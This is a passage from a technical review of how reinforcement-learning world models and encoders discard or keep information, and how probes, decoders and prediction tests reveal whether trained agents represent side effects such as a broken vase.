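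They also froze an encoder trained for walking and used it to learn standing and running, which depend on many of the same features. They add that such an encoder would not transfer to picking up objects, because it would ignore the objects. An object irrelevant to walking is much like the vase, so their claim implies that the encoder would also lose information about side effects. However, the claim follows from a theorem about the exact metric, and they tested transfer only to standing and running.

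A driving test came closer to a feature that matters to people. A simulated car drove along a highway among 20 other vehicles, with a reward for progress and penalties for steering and for the force of collisions. The DBC agent averaged 179 metres, against 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, though its crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's. In a two-dimensional plot of the latent states, images with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as irrelevant to the task. Under this reward it nearly is, since the penalty for a collision of a given force is the same whatever the car hits, but the difference matters to people in the other vehicle. Points that lie close together in such a plot can still differ in the full latent space, so the plot doesn't show that the encoder had lost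 the distinction.

### Giving distractions a latent state of their own

DBC tries to keep distractions out of the latent state altogether. The method of Fu and colleagues, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), gives them a separate one. It trains two world models together, a task model with latent state $s^+$ and a distractor model with latent state $s^-$. Each draws an image, and a learned mask blends the two images into a reconstruction of what the camera saw. Training maximises one objective for each model:

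$$J_{\text{task}} = J_{\text{joint}} + J_{\text{reward}}(s^+) + J_{\text{dyn}}(s^+)$$

$$J_{\text{distractor}} = J_{\text{joint}} + \lambda_1 J_{\text{alone}} - \lambda_2 J_{\text{reward}}(s^-) + J_{\text{dyn}}(s^-)$$

$J_{\text{joint}}$ scores the blended image, and $J_{\text{dyn}}$ scores how well each model predicts its own next latent state. The task model is also trained to predict the reward. This term has a minus sign for the distractor model, so while a small network learns to predict the reward from $s^-$, the distractor model learns to make those predictions bad. $J_{\text{alone}}$ trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself, which prevents it from encoding nothing. The policy learns only from futures imagined in $s^+$.

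TIA beat Dreamer and DBC on control tasks with video backgrounds, although the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ needed tuning for each body. It also improved on Dreamer's successor across six Atari games. In another environment, the agent moved a block to a goal among similar-looking blocks, and TIA's lead grew with the number of extra blocks. This setting most resembled a room full of fragile objects, but Fu and colleagues had switched off collisions between objects, so the agent could not cause side effects by knocking the other blocks out of place.

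Both of TIA's models receive the agent's action, so the distractor model could in principle represent a vase and predict its breakage, but two of TIA's assumptions hinder this. First, TIA assumes that $s^-$ evolves without influence from $s^+$. But Short breaks the vase only when the robot is in the hall, and the robot's location belongs in $s^+$. Second, TIA assumes that $s^-$ contains no information about reward. If someone replaces the vase after every delivery, a new breakage shows that the robot has just taken Short and earned 1, so the training objective penalises the distractor model for recording the breakage. Many side effects result from rewarded actions, so they will correlate with reward in this way even though the reward doesn't measure them.

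Denoised MDPs, the method of Wang and colleagues, can accommodate the vase more easily. In its full form, the latent state has three parts, written here as $x$, $y$ and $w$:

$$x' \sim P(\cdot \mid x, a), \qquad y' \sim P(\cdot \mid y), \qquad w' \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y, w, a)$$

The reward is the sum of a term that depends on $x$ and one that depends on $y$. The part $w$ can respond to everything, including the action, but affects nothing except itself. That describes the vase exactly. The training loss is

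$$L_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_w\big), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

$L_{\text{recon}}$ measures errors in reconstructing images and rewards. Each KL term measures how much the latest image changes the model's estimate of one part from its prior prediction. When $\beta$ is below 1, information in $x$ adds more to the loss than the same information in $y$ or $w$, so training moves as much information out of $x$ as the structure allows. The policy then takes only $x$ as input.

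In their main experiments, however, Wang and colleagues use a simpler version without $w$, because the full one took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. Without $w$, everything the agent can change has to stay in $x$, so the policy has access to features like the frightened bird, which Wang and colleagues call safe to discard.

The table gives average returns on three control tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDPs all train their policies through the learned model. An agent with access to the simulator's true state scored about 910.

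| Background | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 801 | 849 | 770 | 297 |
| Video | 598 | 228 | 407 | 188 |
| Video and a noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 80 |
| Video and a shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 68 |

In a later, less favourable comparison, *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the performance of Denoised MDPs under distraction as moderate, with higher variance.

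Wang and colleagues also built a desk scene in which a robot arm presses a button to turn a television picture green. The scene contained all four kinds of information, including something the arm could change without affecting the reward. Decoded images showed the arm, the button, a lamp and the greenness of the screen in $x$, and the television programme, the camera's movement and the room lighting in $y$. A reader identifies features in these images by what changes from frame to frame. An object the arm never touched would look still whether $x$ or $y$ recorded it, so the images are little evidence of how the model would treat an object the arm knocked over.

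### Which part of the training removes the noise

DBC came last among the four methods in that table on every background, including plain ones, although Zhang and colleagues had found it the most robust method of its time. Luo and colleagues suspected that such conflicts came from how researchers had tested these methods. Most studies measured only return, used one kind of video, and combined the metric loss with other losses, so nobody could tell which loss had removed the distraction.

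Their study covered five methods that train an encoder on a behavioural distance: DBC, a normalised version of DBC by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, and the newer MICo, RAP and SimSR. For comparison, it included plain SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which has a metric loss. It ran them on 370 combinations of task and noise. In 200 of these, extra entries of Gaussian noise were added to the list of measurements, and in 30 more a fixed random matrix also mixed the noise with the measurements. Another 84 used camera images with various backgrounds, and the last 56 tested agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

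Luo and colleagues also measured the encoder directly. Take an observation and make a copy with the same task state but freshly drawn noise. The average distance between their latent states is the positive score, $\text{Pos}$. The average distance between two unrelated observations is the negative score, $\text{Neg}$. The denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

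The denoising factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely and about 0 for one that records only the noise. For example, suppose the delivery robot spends half its time in the hall and half in the detour, while a screen shows red or blue at random. The distance between two latent states is the number of recorded features on which they differ. An encoder that records only the robot's location has $\text{Pos} = 0$ and $\text{Neg} = 0.5$, so its denoising factor is 1. If it also records the screen, $\text{Pos}$ rises to 0.5 and $\text{Neg}$ to 1, and the factor falls to a third.

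The denoising factor can't show whether an encoder has dropped the vase. The copied observation has the same task state as the original, including the vase. The positive score is therefore 0 both for an encoder that records the robot's position and the vase and for one that records only the position, so both have a denoising factor of 1.

SimSR had the best results on most tasks with measurements as input, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both, although earlier studies had often overlooked them. Greyscale video, the usual test in earlier work, was little harder than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. The hardest setting for images was random noise in every background pixel.

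SimSR differed from its rivals in its metric, but it also used self-prediction and normalised its latent vectors. Luo and colleagues therefore gave every method layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each latent vector to a common mean and spread. They tested the change on six tasks with measurements. The returns below are averages of their results across those tasks.

| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Return before | Return with layer normalisation |
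|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC, normalised version | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled the return of DeepMDP, which was trained without a metric loss, and brought it level with SimSR. SimSR's own return hardly changed, since it already normalised its latent vectors in another way. Removing self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR sharply reduced its performance.

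Return still depends on the whole agent, so a final experiment isolated the metric's effect on the encoder. A SAC agent collected the data, and a separate encoder, which had no influence on the agent, learned from the metric loss alone. Encoders trained this way filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor, and adding reward prediction improved it only slightly.

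This is partly because practical methods only approximate the exact metric. They estimate distances under the agent's current policy, but they use rewards stored under earlier policies and an imperfect transition model. They therefore lose the exact metric's guarantee that noise alone never separates two observations. The experiments covered only simulated bodies and one base algorithm, so the balance could differ in other settings.

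This result weakens the inference that an agent that ignores noise will also ignore side effects, such as a broken vase. The metric loss is the part of training that would make the encoder represent an intact and a broken vase similarly. Most of the resistance to noise came instead from self-prediction and normalisation, which don't require the encoder to discard information about the vase, so an agent can become very good at ignoring noise without any training that removes this information.

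### World models from 2026

Recent work applies similar ideas to world models that learn from recorded data. *CF-JEPA* builds on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. It splits the latent state into a controllable part $z^c$ with 128 dimensions and an uncontrollable part $z^u$ with 64. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{forward}} + \alpha L_{\text{inverse}} + \beta L_{\text{adversarial}} + \gamma L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

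The forward term measures errors in predicting each part from its own past. Only the prediction for $z^c$ also uses the action. The inverse term trains $z^c$ to encode which action the agent took, and the adversarial term trains $z^u$ not to. SIGReg spreads the latent states out so that the encoder can't map every image to the same point.

The experiments added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. They compared the model with LeWM, which has no inverse term, and Sensorimotor World Models (SMWM), which has one but doesn't split the latent state. The table shows the share of trials in which each agent reached its goal. All results with rectangles come from models trained with them.

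| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a thin arm to a target | None | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Moving a thin arm to a target | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a block | None | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pushing a block | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pushing a block | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The split helps when there are distractions but hurts performance when there are none. In the block-pushing task, CF-JEPA did better with two rectangles than with none. The proposed explanation is that SIGReg forces the model to put something into $z^u$, so without distractions the model moved useful information about the block there. A probe supported this explanation, since the block's position and angle were easier to read from $z^c$ after training with rectangles. A latent group may therefore not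 contain what its label suggests.

In another task from the same work, a simulated robot arm moved a cube, and the agent's commands specified where the arm's hand should go. The agent succeeded just as often when the whole scene was covered, because it only needed the latent state of the goal image. Its success therefore couldn't show how well the encoder represented the current scene. In a variant where the agent controlled the joints and had to see the arm, CF-JEPA led SMWM by 0.53 to 0.38 at a tolerance of 3 centimetres.

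CF-JEPA plans without a reward. It receives an image of the goal and prefers plans whose predicted controllable states stay close to it:

$$C = \sum_{k} \|z^c_k - z^c_{\text{goal}}\|$$

This could protect a vase if the goal image shows it intact and $z^c$ records it, because a plan predicted to break the vase would then have a higher cost. But the inverse term doesn't ensure that $z^c$ records the vase, since the movement of the robot's own body may already reveal the action. Fu and colleagues had similarly objected that inverse models easily capture an arm, but not always the object it pushes. The block-pushing results are encouraging because the encoder was trained without any reward signal to indicate that the block mattered. However, the recordings came from experts who were pushing the block, and a vase that breaks once would appear far less often in such data.

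CausalDreamer, the four-group model of Jha and colleagues, is trained so that the original video model's latent state can be reconstructed from all the groups together, which favours keeping information about the vase in at least one group. In the two tasks of their background test, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent state. Training the original model further without the four groups did not raise its planning score, so the grouping probably explains CausalDreamer's modest gain. However, CausalDreamer did worse than the original in all three mazes with a changed layout, and the study reports no significance tests.

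### Why ignoring a video is different from forgetting a vase

Self-prediction can push an encoder to drop noise without pushing it to drop vases. Suppose the screen in the delivery hall turns red or blue at random at each step, and the encoder records the colour as 0 or 1. The best prediction of the next colour is 0.5, which adds a squared error of 0.25 at every step. Recording the vase adds no error once the model has learned that Short breaks it. Dropping the screen therefore lowers the loss, but dropping the vase doesn't. (Stop-gradient, which holds the prediction target fixed, weakens the pressure to drop the screen.) An encoder that ignores random noise may have learned to drop whatever it can't predict, which wouldn't include most vases because they are easy to predict.

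The factored models are more informative because they assign the vase to a specific factor. The table shows which factor contains a feature that the agent can change but that never affects reward.

| Model | Where the feature belongs | Does the policy or planner use that part? |
|---|---|---|
| TIA | The distractor model, along with uncontrollable distractions | No |
| Denoised MDP, main experiments | $x$, along with reward-relevant features | Yes |
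| Denoised MDP, full version | A part of its own, $w$ | No |
| CF-JEPA | $z^c$, along with everything else controllable | Yes |
| CausalDreamer | A group of its own | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' model also has a separate group for these features but does not pass it to the policy. CausalDreamer instead passes all four groups to the network that scores its plans, so the planner has access to information about a vase in any of them.

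These designs imply which part of the model should represent the vase, but the published results give little evidence that it is represented there. In TIA's block experiment, the agent was prevented from disturbing the other blocks. Denoised MDPs compared its two versions on training time and performance. CF-JEPA's probe read the position of a block that the agent had to move to reach its goal. Jha and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether CausalDreamer's controllable groups capture the effect of the action. Their dynamics model also lets the action influence all four groups when it predicts the next latent state, so the separation between controllable and uncontrollable groups may be lost during prediction.

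Their background test could show whether the encoder represents the vase with only a small change. An experimenter could render the same moment with an intact and a broken vase and record which groups change. To test whether the model also predicts the damage, the experimenter could have it predict the latent state after taking Short from the intact scene, then compare that prediction with the latent state of the scene after a real breakage.

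## Inspection: what can be read from the networks of trained agents

A robot with an exact model of the delivery task and a robot with the two-state model earn the same return. To find out which model a trained network resembles, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict one chosen feature from those numbers.

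### How a probe works

The experimenter first freezes the agent's network, so that nothing in it changes any more. For many observations, the experimenter then records the activations $z$ and the true value $c$ of the feature, which usually comes from the simulator. A linear probe predicts the feature with a weighted sum,

$$\hat c = w \cdot z + b$$

and the experimenter fits the weights on part of the data and tests them on the rest. The usual score is

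$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average value of the feature. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. A score below 0 means that the probe did worse on new data than this constant guess.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading when a feature has only two values and one is much more common. A robot that takes Short 100 times sees an intact vase in its first image and shards in the other 99, so a probe that outputs "broken" for every image is right 99% of the time. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

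A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. Suppose two units are both on or both off when the vase is intact, and exactly one is on when it is broken. No weighted sum of the two units separates these cases, but a network with one hidden layer can. However, a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the agent's network. Given enough photographs, it could learn to recognise vases from the pixels alone, and its success would then reveal little about the agent.

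Even a good score from a simple probe doesn't show that training taught the network anything. Three controls help to interpret it:

- **An untrained network.** The experimenter probes a copy with random weights. Random layers scramble an image but may still preserve much of its content, so only an improvement over this copy is evidence of learning.
- **Shuffled labels.** The experimenter assigns the feature's values to the wrong observations, or uses random numbers. A probe that still scores well on new data points to an error in the test.
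- **The raw input.** The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on the pixels. If it does equally well, the network has not made the feature any easier to read.

These controls were designed to show that a network has acquired a feature, but they can also help show that it has lost one. McGrath and colleagues point out that a layer can't add information to its input, but can only lose information or make it easier to extract. If a probe read the vase's condition from an untrained network but not from the trained one, training would have either removed the feature or encoded it in a form the probe couldn't read.

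To separate these two explanations, the experimenter could train a second agent as a further control, with the same architecture but a reward that depends on the vase. If the same kind of probe found the vase in the second agent but not in the first, a weak probe would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

### Readable features and used features

A network can contain a feature that none of its outputs depend on. Imagine a robot that always takes Long, with a latent state of two numbers. The first, $x$, is 0 in the hall and 1 in the detour, and the second, $y$, is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The network computes value as

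$$v = 4.74 + 0.53x + 0y$$

A probe that reads $y$ will identify the vase's condition perfectly, but changing $y$ has no effect on the value.

A probe may also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the feature. For a robot that always takes Short, the vase is intact exactly when no delivery has taken place. A network that recorded only whether the run had just begun would therefore pass the test. McGrath and colleagues note that testing on new data doesn't solve this problem, because the correlation is usually present in the new data too. In the delivery task, an experimenter could remove this correlation by starting each test run with an intact or a broken vase at random.

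Causal interventions test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the outputs. One method edits the input, for example by replacing the vase with shards in an otherwise identical image. Another shifts the activations in the direction of the probe's weights:

$$z' = z + \alpha \hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. If the outputs change as they would after a real change in the feature, the network probably uses that direction.

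Editing the board and shifting the activations both have problems. McGrath and colleagues describe a chess position in which a queen shields its king from attack. The queen can't be made safe from capture without exposing the king to check, so an edit to the board changes several concepts at once. Shifting the activations avoids this problem but may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's outputs may then be meaningless. A large enough shift in almost any direction will change the outputs, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of equally large shifts in random directions.

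For side effects, it also matters which output is measured after the intervention. In the original delivery task, value and the best action don't depend on the vase even for an agent with an exact model, so an intervention that left both unchanged wouldn't show whether the model predicts breakage. A more informative test would change the latent state from "broken" to "intact", have the model predict the results of Wait and Short separately from that state, and probe each predicted state. If the model predicts breakage, the probe should find the vase intact after Wait and broken after Short.

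### AlphaZero's chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues applied linear probes to AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which learns by playing against itself, without human examples. Because AlphaZero has the rules of the game, its network only has to estimate the value of a position and the probability of each move, and doesn't have to predict the board after a move.

The main part of the network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. They trained probes for every layer and for many versions of the network saved over a million training steps. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. A penalty on each probe's weights kept it from combining too many activations.

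Probes could read many concepts from AlphaZero's network. From about 64,000 training steps onwards, they predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes for many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly, and a second training run gave similar results. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to read from one layer to the next. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, although the search could have done this instead.

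The raw-input control shows which successes are uninformative. Probes could read a simple count of a player's pieces from every layer, but just as well from the input.

Some concepts, including threats and the difference in material between the players, were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder later. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may re-encode it nonlinearly. A delivery robot's network could similarly detect the vase in an early layer, as one object among many, and lose that information before the layers that compute value. A probe of the last layer alone would then miss the vase.

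However, nearly all chess concepts bear on winning. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from the concepts, material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Representing these features helps the network earn reward, so their presence doesn't show what happens to features like the vase. The failed probes don't show this either, because many of them concerned pawns, which also matter for winning, and the penalty on weights may have prevented a probe from reading a feature spread over many squares.

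### MuZero's latent states

MuZero is a closer match to the question because it learns its own dynamics from rewards, values and search results. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained it on MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity. They gave MuZero a latent state of only four numbers so they could draw it, then encoded states from the whole range of positions and velocities and projected the results into three dimensions.

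Before training, nearly all the latent states lay close together. Near the end, the projection largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, stretched in some places and compressed in others. It also placed some neighbouring grid points far apart when their values were very different and the car could not move directly between them. MuZero recovered much of the state without being trained to. But accurate values already require both position and velocity, because both affect how soon the car can reach the goal, and MountainCar has nothing like the vase, which the reward ignores.

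Another result from the same experiment affects how one should probe MuZero for predictions. De Vries and colleagues computed the latent states of a successful run by encoding every real observation, then computed them again by encoding only the first observation and repeatedly applying the dynamics function with the same actions. The two sequences should describe the same events, but they diverged into different regions of the latent space. This happened repeatedly across experiments, and nothing in MuZero's loss prevents it.

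A vase probe fitted to encoded observations could therefore fail on predicted states even if those states contained the same information in different coordinates. An experimenter would need to fit a second probe to the predicted states. The test cases should include some where the action alone doesn't determine whether the vase is broken, such as Wait with the vase intact and Wait with it broken.

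### How well MuZero's model predicts reward

Instead of examining latent states, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicts with the rewards that actually follow. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the error is

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

where $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ the predicted one. For example, three short deliveries earn 2.71, so a model that predicts 2.5 has an error of 0.21. He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

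He and colleagues began with the easiest case, the policy that had gathered the training data. Errors were close to 0 over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the number of steps the model predicts during training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). MuZero's loss is meant to enforce value equivalence, but they conclude that the resulting models are not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

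They then evaluated every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also tested models and policies from different stages of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating policies that the same agent learned later, so planning with those models would not reliably have found the better policies.

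He and colleagues confirmed that these errors limit planning. They replaced the learned value estimates in MuZero's search with simulated play inside the model, and removed the policy network's guidance so that the search treated all actions alike. In Cart Pole, this search had some success but did much worse than the same search with the real dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. In normal use, the policy network directs the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

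This weakness matters for anyone who hopes to use an agent's own model to find a less harmful plan. If a robot nearly always takes Short, its model will probably be least accurate about Long, the route that spares the vase. He and colleagues measured errors in the model's predictions of reward, which it is trained to make. Training does even less to make a MuZero model accurate about the vase.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

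A decoder is a network that draws an observation from a latent state. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used one to examine MuZero in five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder together with the agent by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

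The decoder term penalises differences between the drawn and the real observation. The consistency term, used only for the Atari games, is a form of self-prediction.

The decoder's loss term also changes the encoder and the dynamics function, so it trains the latent state to retain the image. The decoded images therefore don't show what MuZero would retain if it learned only from its usual targets. A decoder meant only for inspection would have to be trained after the agent, or at least without changing the agent's weights.

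In the board games, the drawings matched the real positions well and blurred only after many predicted steps. The Atari drawings were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. The decoder couldn't draw Breakout's ball even from latent states encoded directly from real frames, although the agent scored 359 points on average. An agent could hardly score that high without tracking the ball, so its latent state very probably contained the ball's position. The ball covers only a tiny part of a 96-by-96 image, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. If a vase were missing from a decoded picture, that would be equally weak evidence that it was missing from the latent state.

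Guei and colleagues also varied $\lambda_d$ in Breakout from 1 to 35. At 15 or below, most of the drawings were wrong, and at 25 or above they were much better. The average score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend. MuZero's success in this game therefore didn't depend on whether a decoder could rebuild the screen.

In the Gomoku search trees, the decoded boards for impossible positions, such as those past the end of a game, were blurred, but the value estimates still matched the result for about ten steps beyond the end. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the mean over many predicted positions was more accurate than a single prediction. Averaging has limits, since performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman with thousands of simulations per move.

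### World models trained on observations

Training a world model to predict observations directly encourages it to represent whatever is visible. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such models on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. For each game, Zhang used 10,000 frames and read the true object positions from the console's memory.

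The table gives the $r^2$ of linear probes on Breakout, with the best layer for each trained model.

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

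The results for the ball are the most informative because linear probes couldn't locate it from the raw pixels, so the trained models must have made its position easier to read. For the paddle and the score, the probes did about as well on raw pixels as on the models' activations, so those results show only that the models preserved what was already easy to read. The choice of probe also mattered. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an $r^2$ of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91.

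Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probe directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the features. The evidence falls short of confirmation because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and did not check whether the predictions changed as if the ball or paddle had moved.

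In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM, the model used as a baseline for CF-JEPA. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, linear probes recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. With nonlinear probes, both correlations were at least 0.99. Like CF-JEPA, LeWM was trained without any reward that would mark the block as important.

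Maes and colleagues also trained a decoder without letting it influence the world model, which avoids the ambiguity in Guei and colleagues' drawings. The decoder could rebuild the scene from a latent state of 192 numbers. Decoded predictions of a robot arm moving a cube kept the overall layout but lost details such as the angle of the gripper.

In another test, Maes and colleagues compared LeWM's predictions with altered recordings. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the prediction error rose significantly in all three environments. When an object suddenly changed colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant, possibly because the latent state contains less information about colour than about position. If so, damage that changes an object's appearance but not its position, such as a stain, might be harder to detect in the latent state than an object the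 robot had knocked aside.

### Accurate states with inaccurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested representation and prediction separately. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that corresponds to the true state $s$, let $f$ be the real dynamics and let $\hat f$ be the model's dynamics. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

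$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a, \qquad \text{and} \quad r(s) \neq r(t) \ \text{ whenever } s \neq t$$

The left-hand condition requires that predicting in latent space gives the same result as acting in the real environment and encoding the outcome. The two-state delivery model satisfies this condition because it correctly predicts the robot's place after every action. It fails the other condition because it merges states where the vase is intact with states where it is broken. Faithfulness therefore rules out the omissions that bisimulation permits.

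To measure prediction accuracy, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started the model from a real observation, gave it a recorded series of actions, and had it predict $H$ steps ahead. They compared the predicted latent states with those encoded from the real observations, using an $R^2$ score that they call latent rollout consistency. They used nonlinear probes to measure how much of the true state the encoder kept.

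They applied both tests to LeWM, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 reconstructs observations and predicts reward, while TD-MPC2 predicts reward and value without reconstruction. The table shows results for CartPole, where the agent swings up a pole attached to a cart. The velocity error is a percentage of the error with shuffled labels, so a useless probe would score about 100%.

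| Model | Consistency after 10 steps, exact measurements as input | Consistency after 10 steps, images as input | Velocity error, images as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 10.2% |

With images as input, velocity was about equally readable from all three models, but their predictions differed greatly in quality, which a probe of the current latent state would have missed. A latent state can also be fairly predictable even if it lacks an important feature. When LeWM received only a single frame, which can't show motion, its velocity error rose to about 130%, but its consistency was still 79.4%.

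Consistency didn't correlate with reward either. Across the tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could succeed even when their predictions were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for errors in the dynamics. LeWM has no such networks and must plan with its predictions alone. On CartPole, its reward was 151 with images and 757 with exact measurements.

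These tasks are deterministic and very simple, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model. The results also complicate the search for omitted side effects. The models mispredicted positions and velocities that their own reward depended on, so if a model failed to predict a breaking vase, that wouldn't show it failed because the vase was irrelevant to reward. An experimenter would have to compare the vase with a reward-relevant object that was equally hard to see and to predict.

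### Features that resemble side effects

None of the experiments above probes an agent trained on reward alone for a feature that the agent can change but that never affects reward. The score displayed in Breakout is close to such a feature. The agent changes it by playing, but it adds almost nothing to a prediction of future reward if the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks are already known.

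Zhang's probes recovered the score almost perfectly from both observation-trained models, but they may have relied on the gaps in the wall, because the score rises as bricks disappear. In the Atari games that Guei and colleagues studied, the decoded score tended to blur once MuZero's dynamics function had predicted a few steps ahead, even though the model was trained to retain the picture. This would be expected if the dynamics function drops features that don't affect reward. But the digits are also small and change often, and moving objects that mattered to the agent blurred too.

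*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examined events much more like real side effects, using a robot arm in two cooking tasks. In one, wax in a pan could overheat, and in the other, rice could spill from an opaque bottle. The world models learned from recorded observations and actions, and a separate classifier learned to recognise unsafe latent states. The results show another way a model can lack information about harm, but they don't show what reward-based training would discard, because the world models weren't trained that way.

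For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a Dreamer model on 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. They counted the wax as overheated above 72°C. An ordinary camera shows overheating only indirectly, through melting, while an infrared camera measures the temperature. Linear probes on the encoded images from the ordinary camera classified 87% of the cases correctly, but their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, was only 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. With infrared images, balanced accuracy was 98.3%.

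The missing information worsened both prediction and behaviour. In 16-step predictions from held-out recordings, the model with only the ordinary camera wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. Kim and colleagues then used each model to train a safety controller to lift the pan in time. Over 20 trials, the controller with both cameras always succeeded, while the one with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time.

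In the rice task, the model with only an ordinary camera could recognise a spill afterwards but often could not predict it. Once more than a few grains had fallen onto the plate, the spill was plainly visible, and probes on the camera's encoded images recognised it with a balanced accuracy of 98.8%. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake only once. Before the rice fell, the camera images didn't show whether the bottle was full.

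## Comparisons of training signals: reconstruction, control and curiosity

In the wax experiment, the camera limited what the model could record about overheating. The training signal also limits the model, because it affects which visible details a network preserves. Researchers study this effect by changing the signal while keeping the agent's sensors and tasks the same. MuZero learns from rewards, values and the results of its own search. Other agents learn by rebuilding images, working out which action they took, seeking surprising outcomes, or seeking control over their surroundings.

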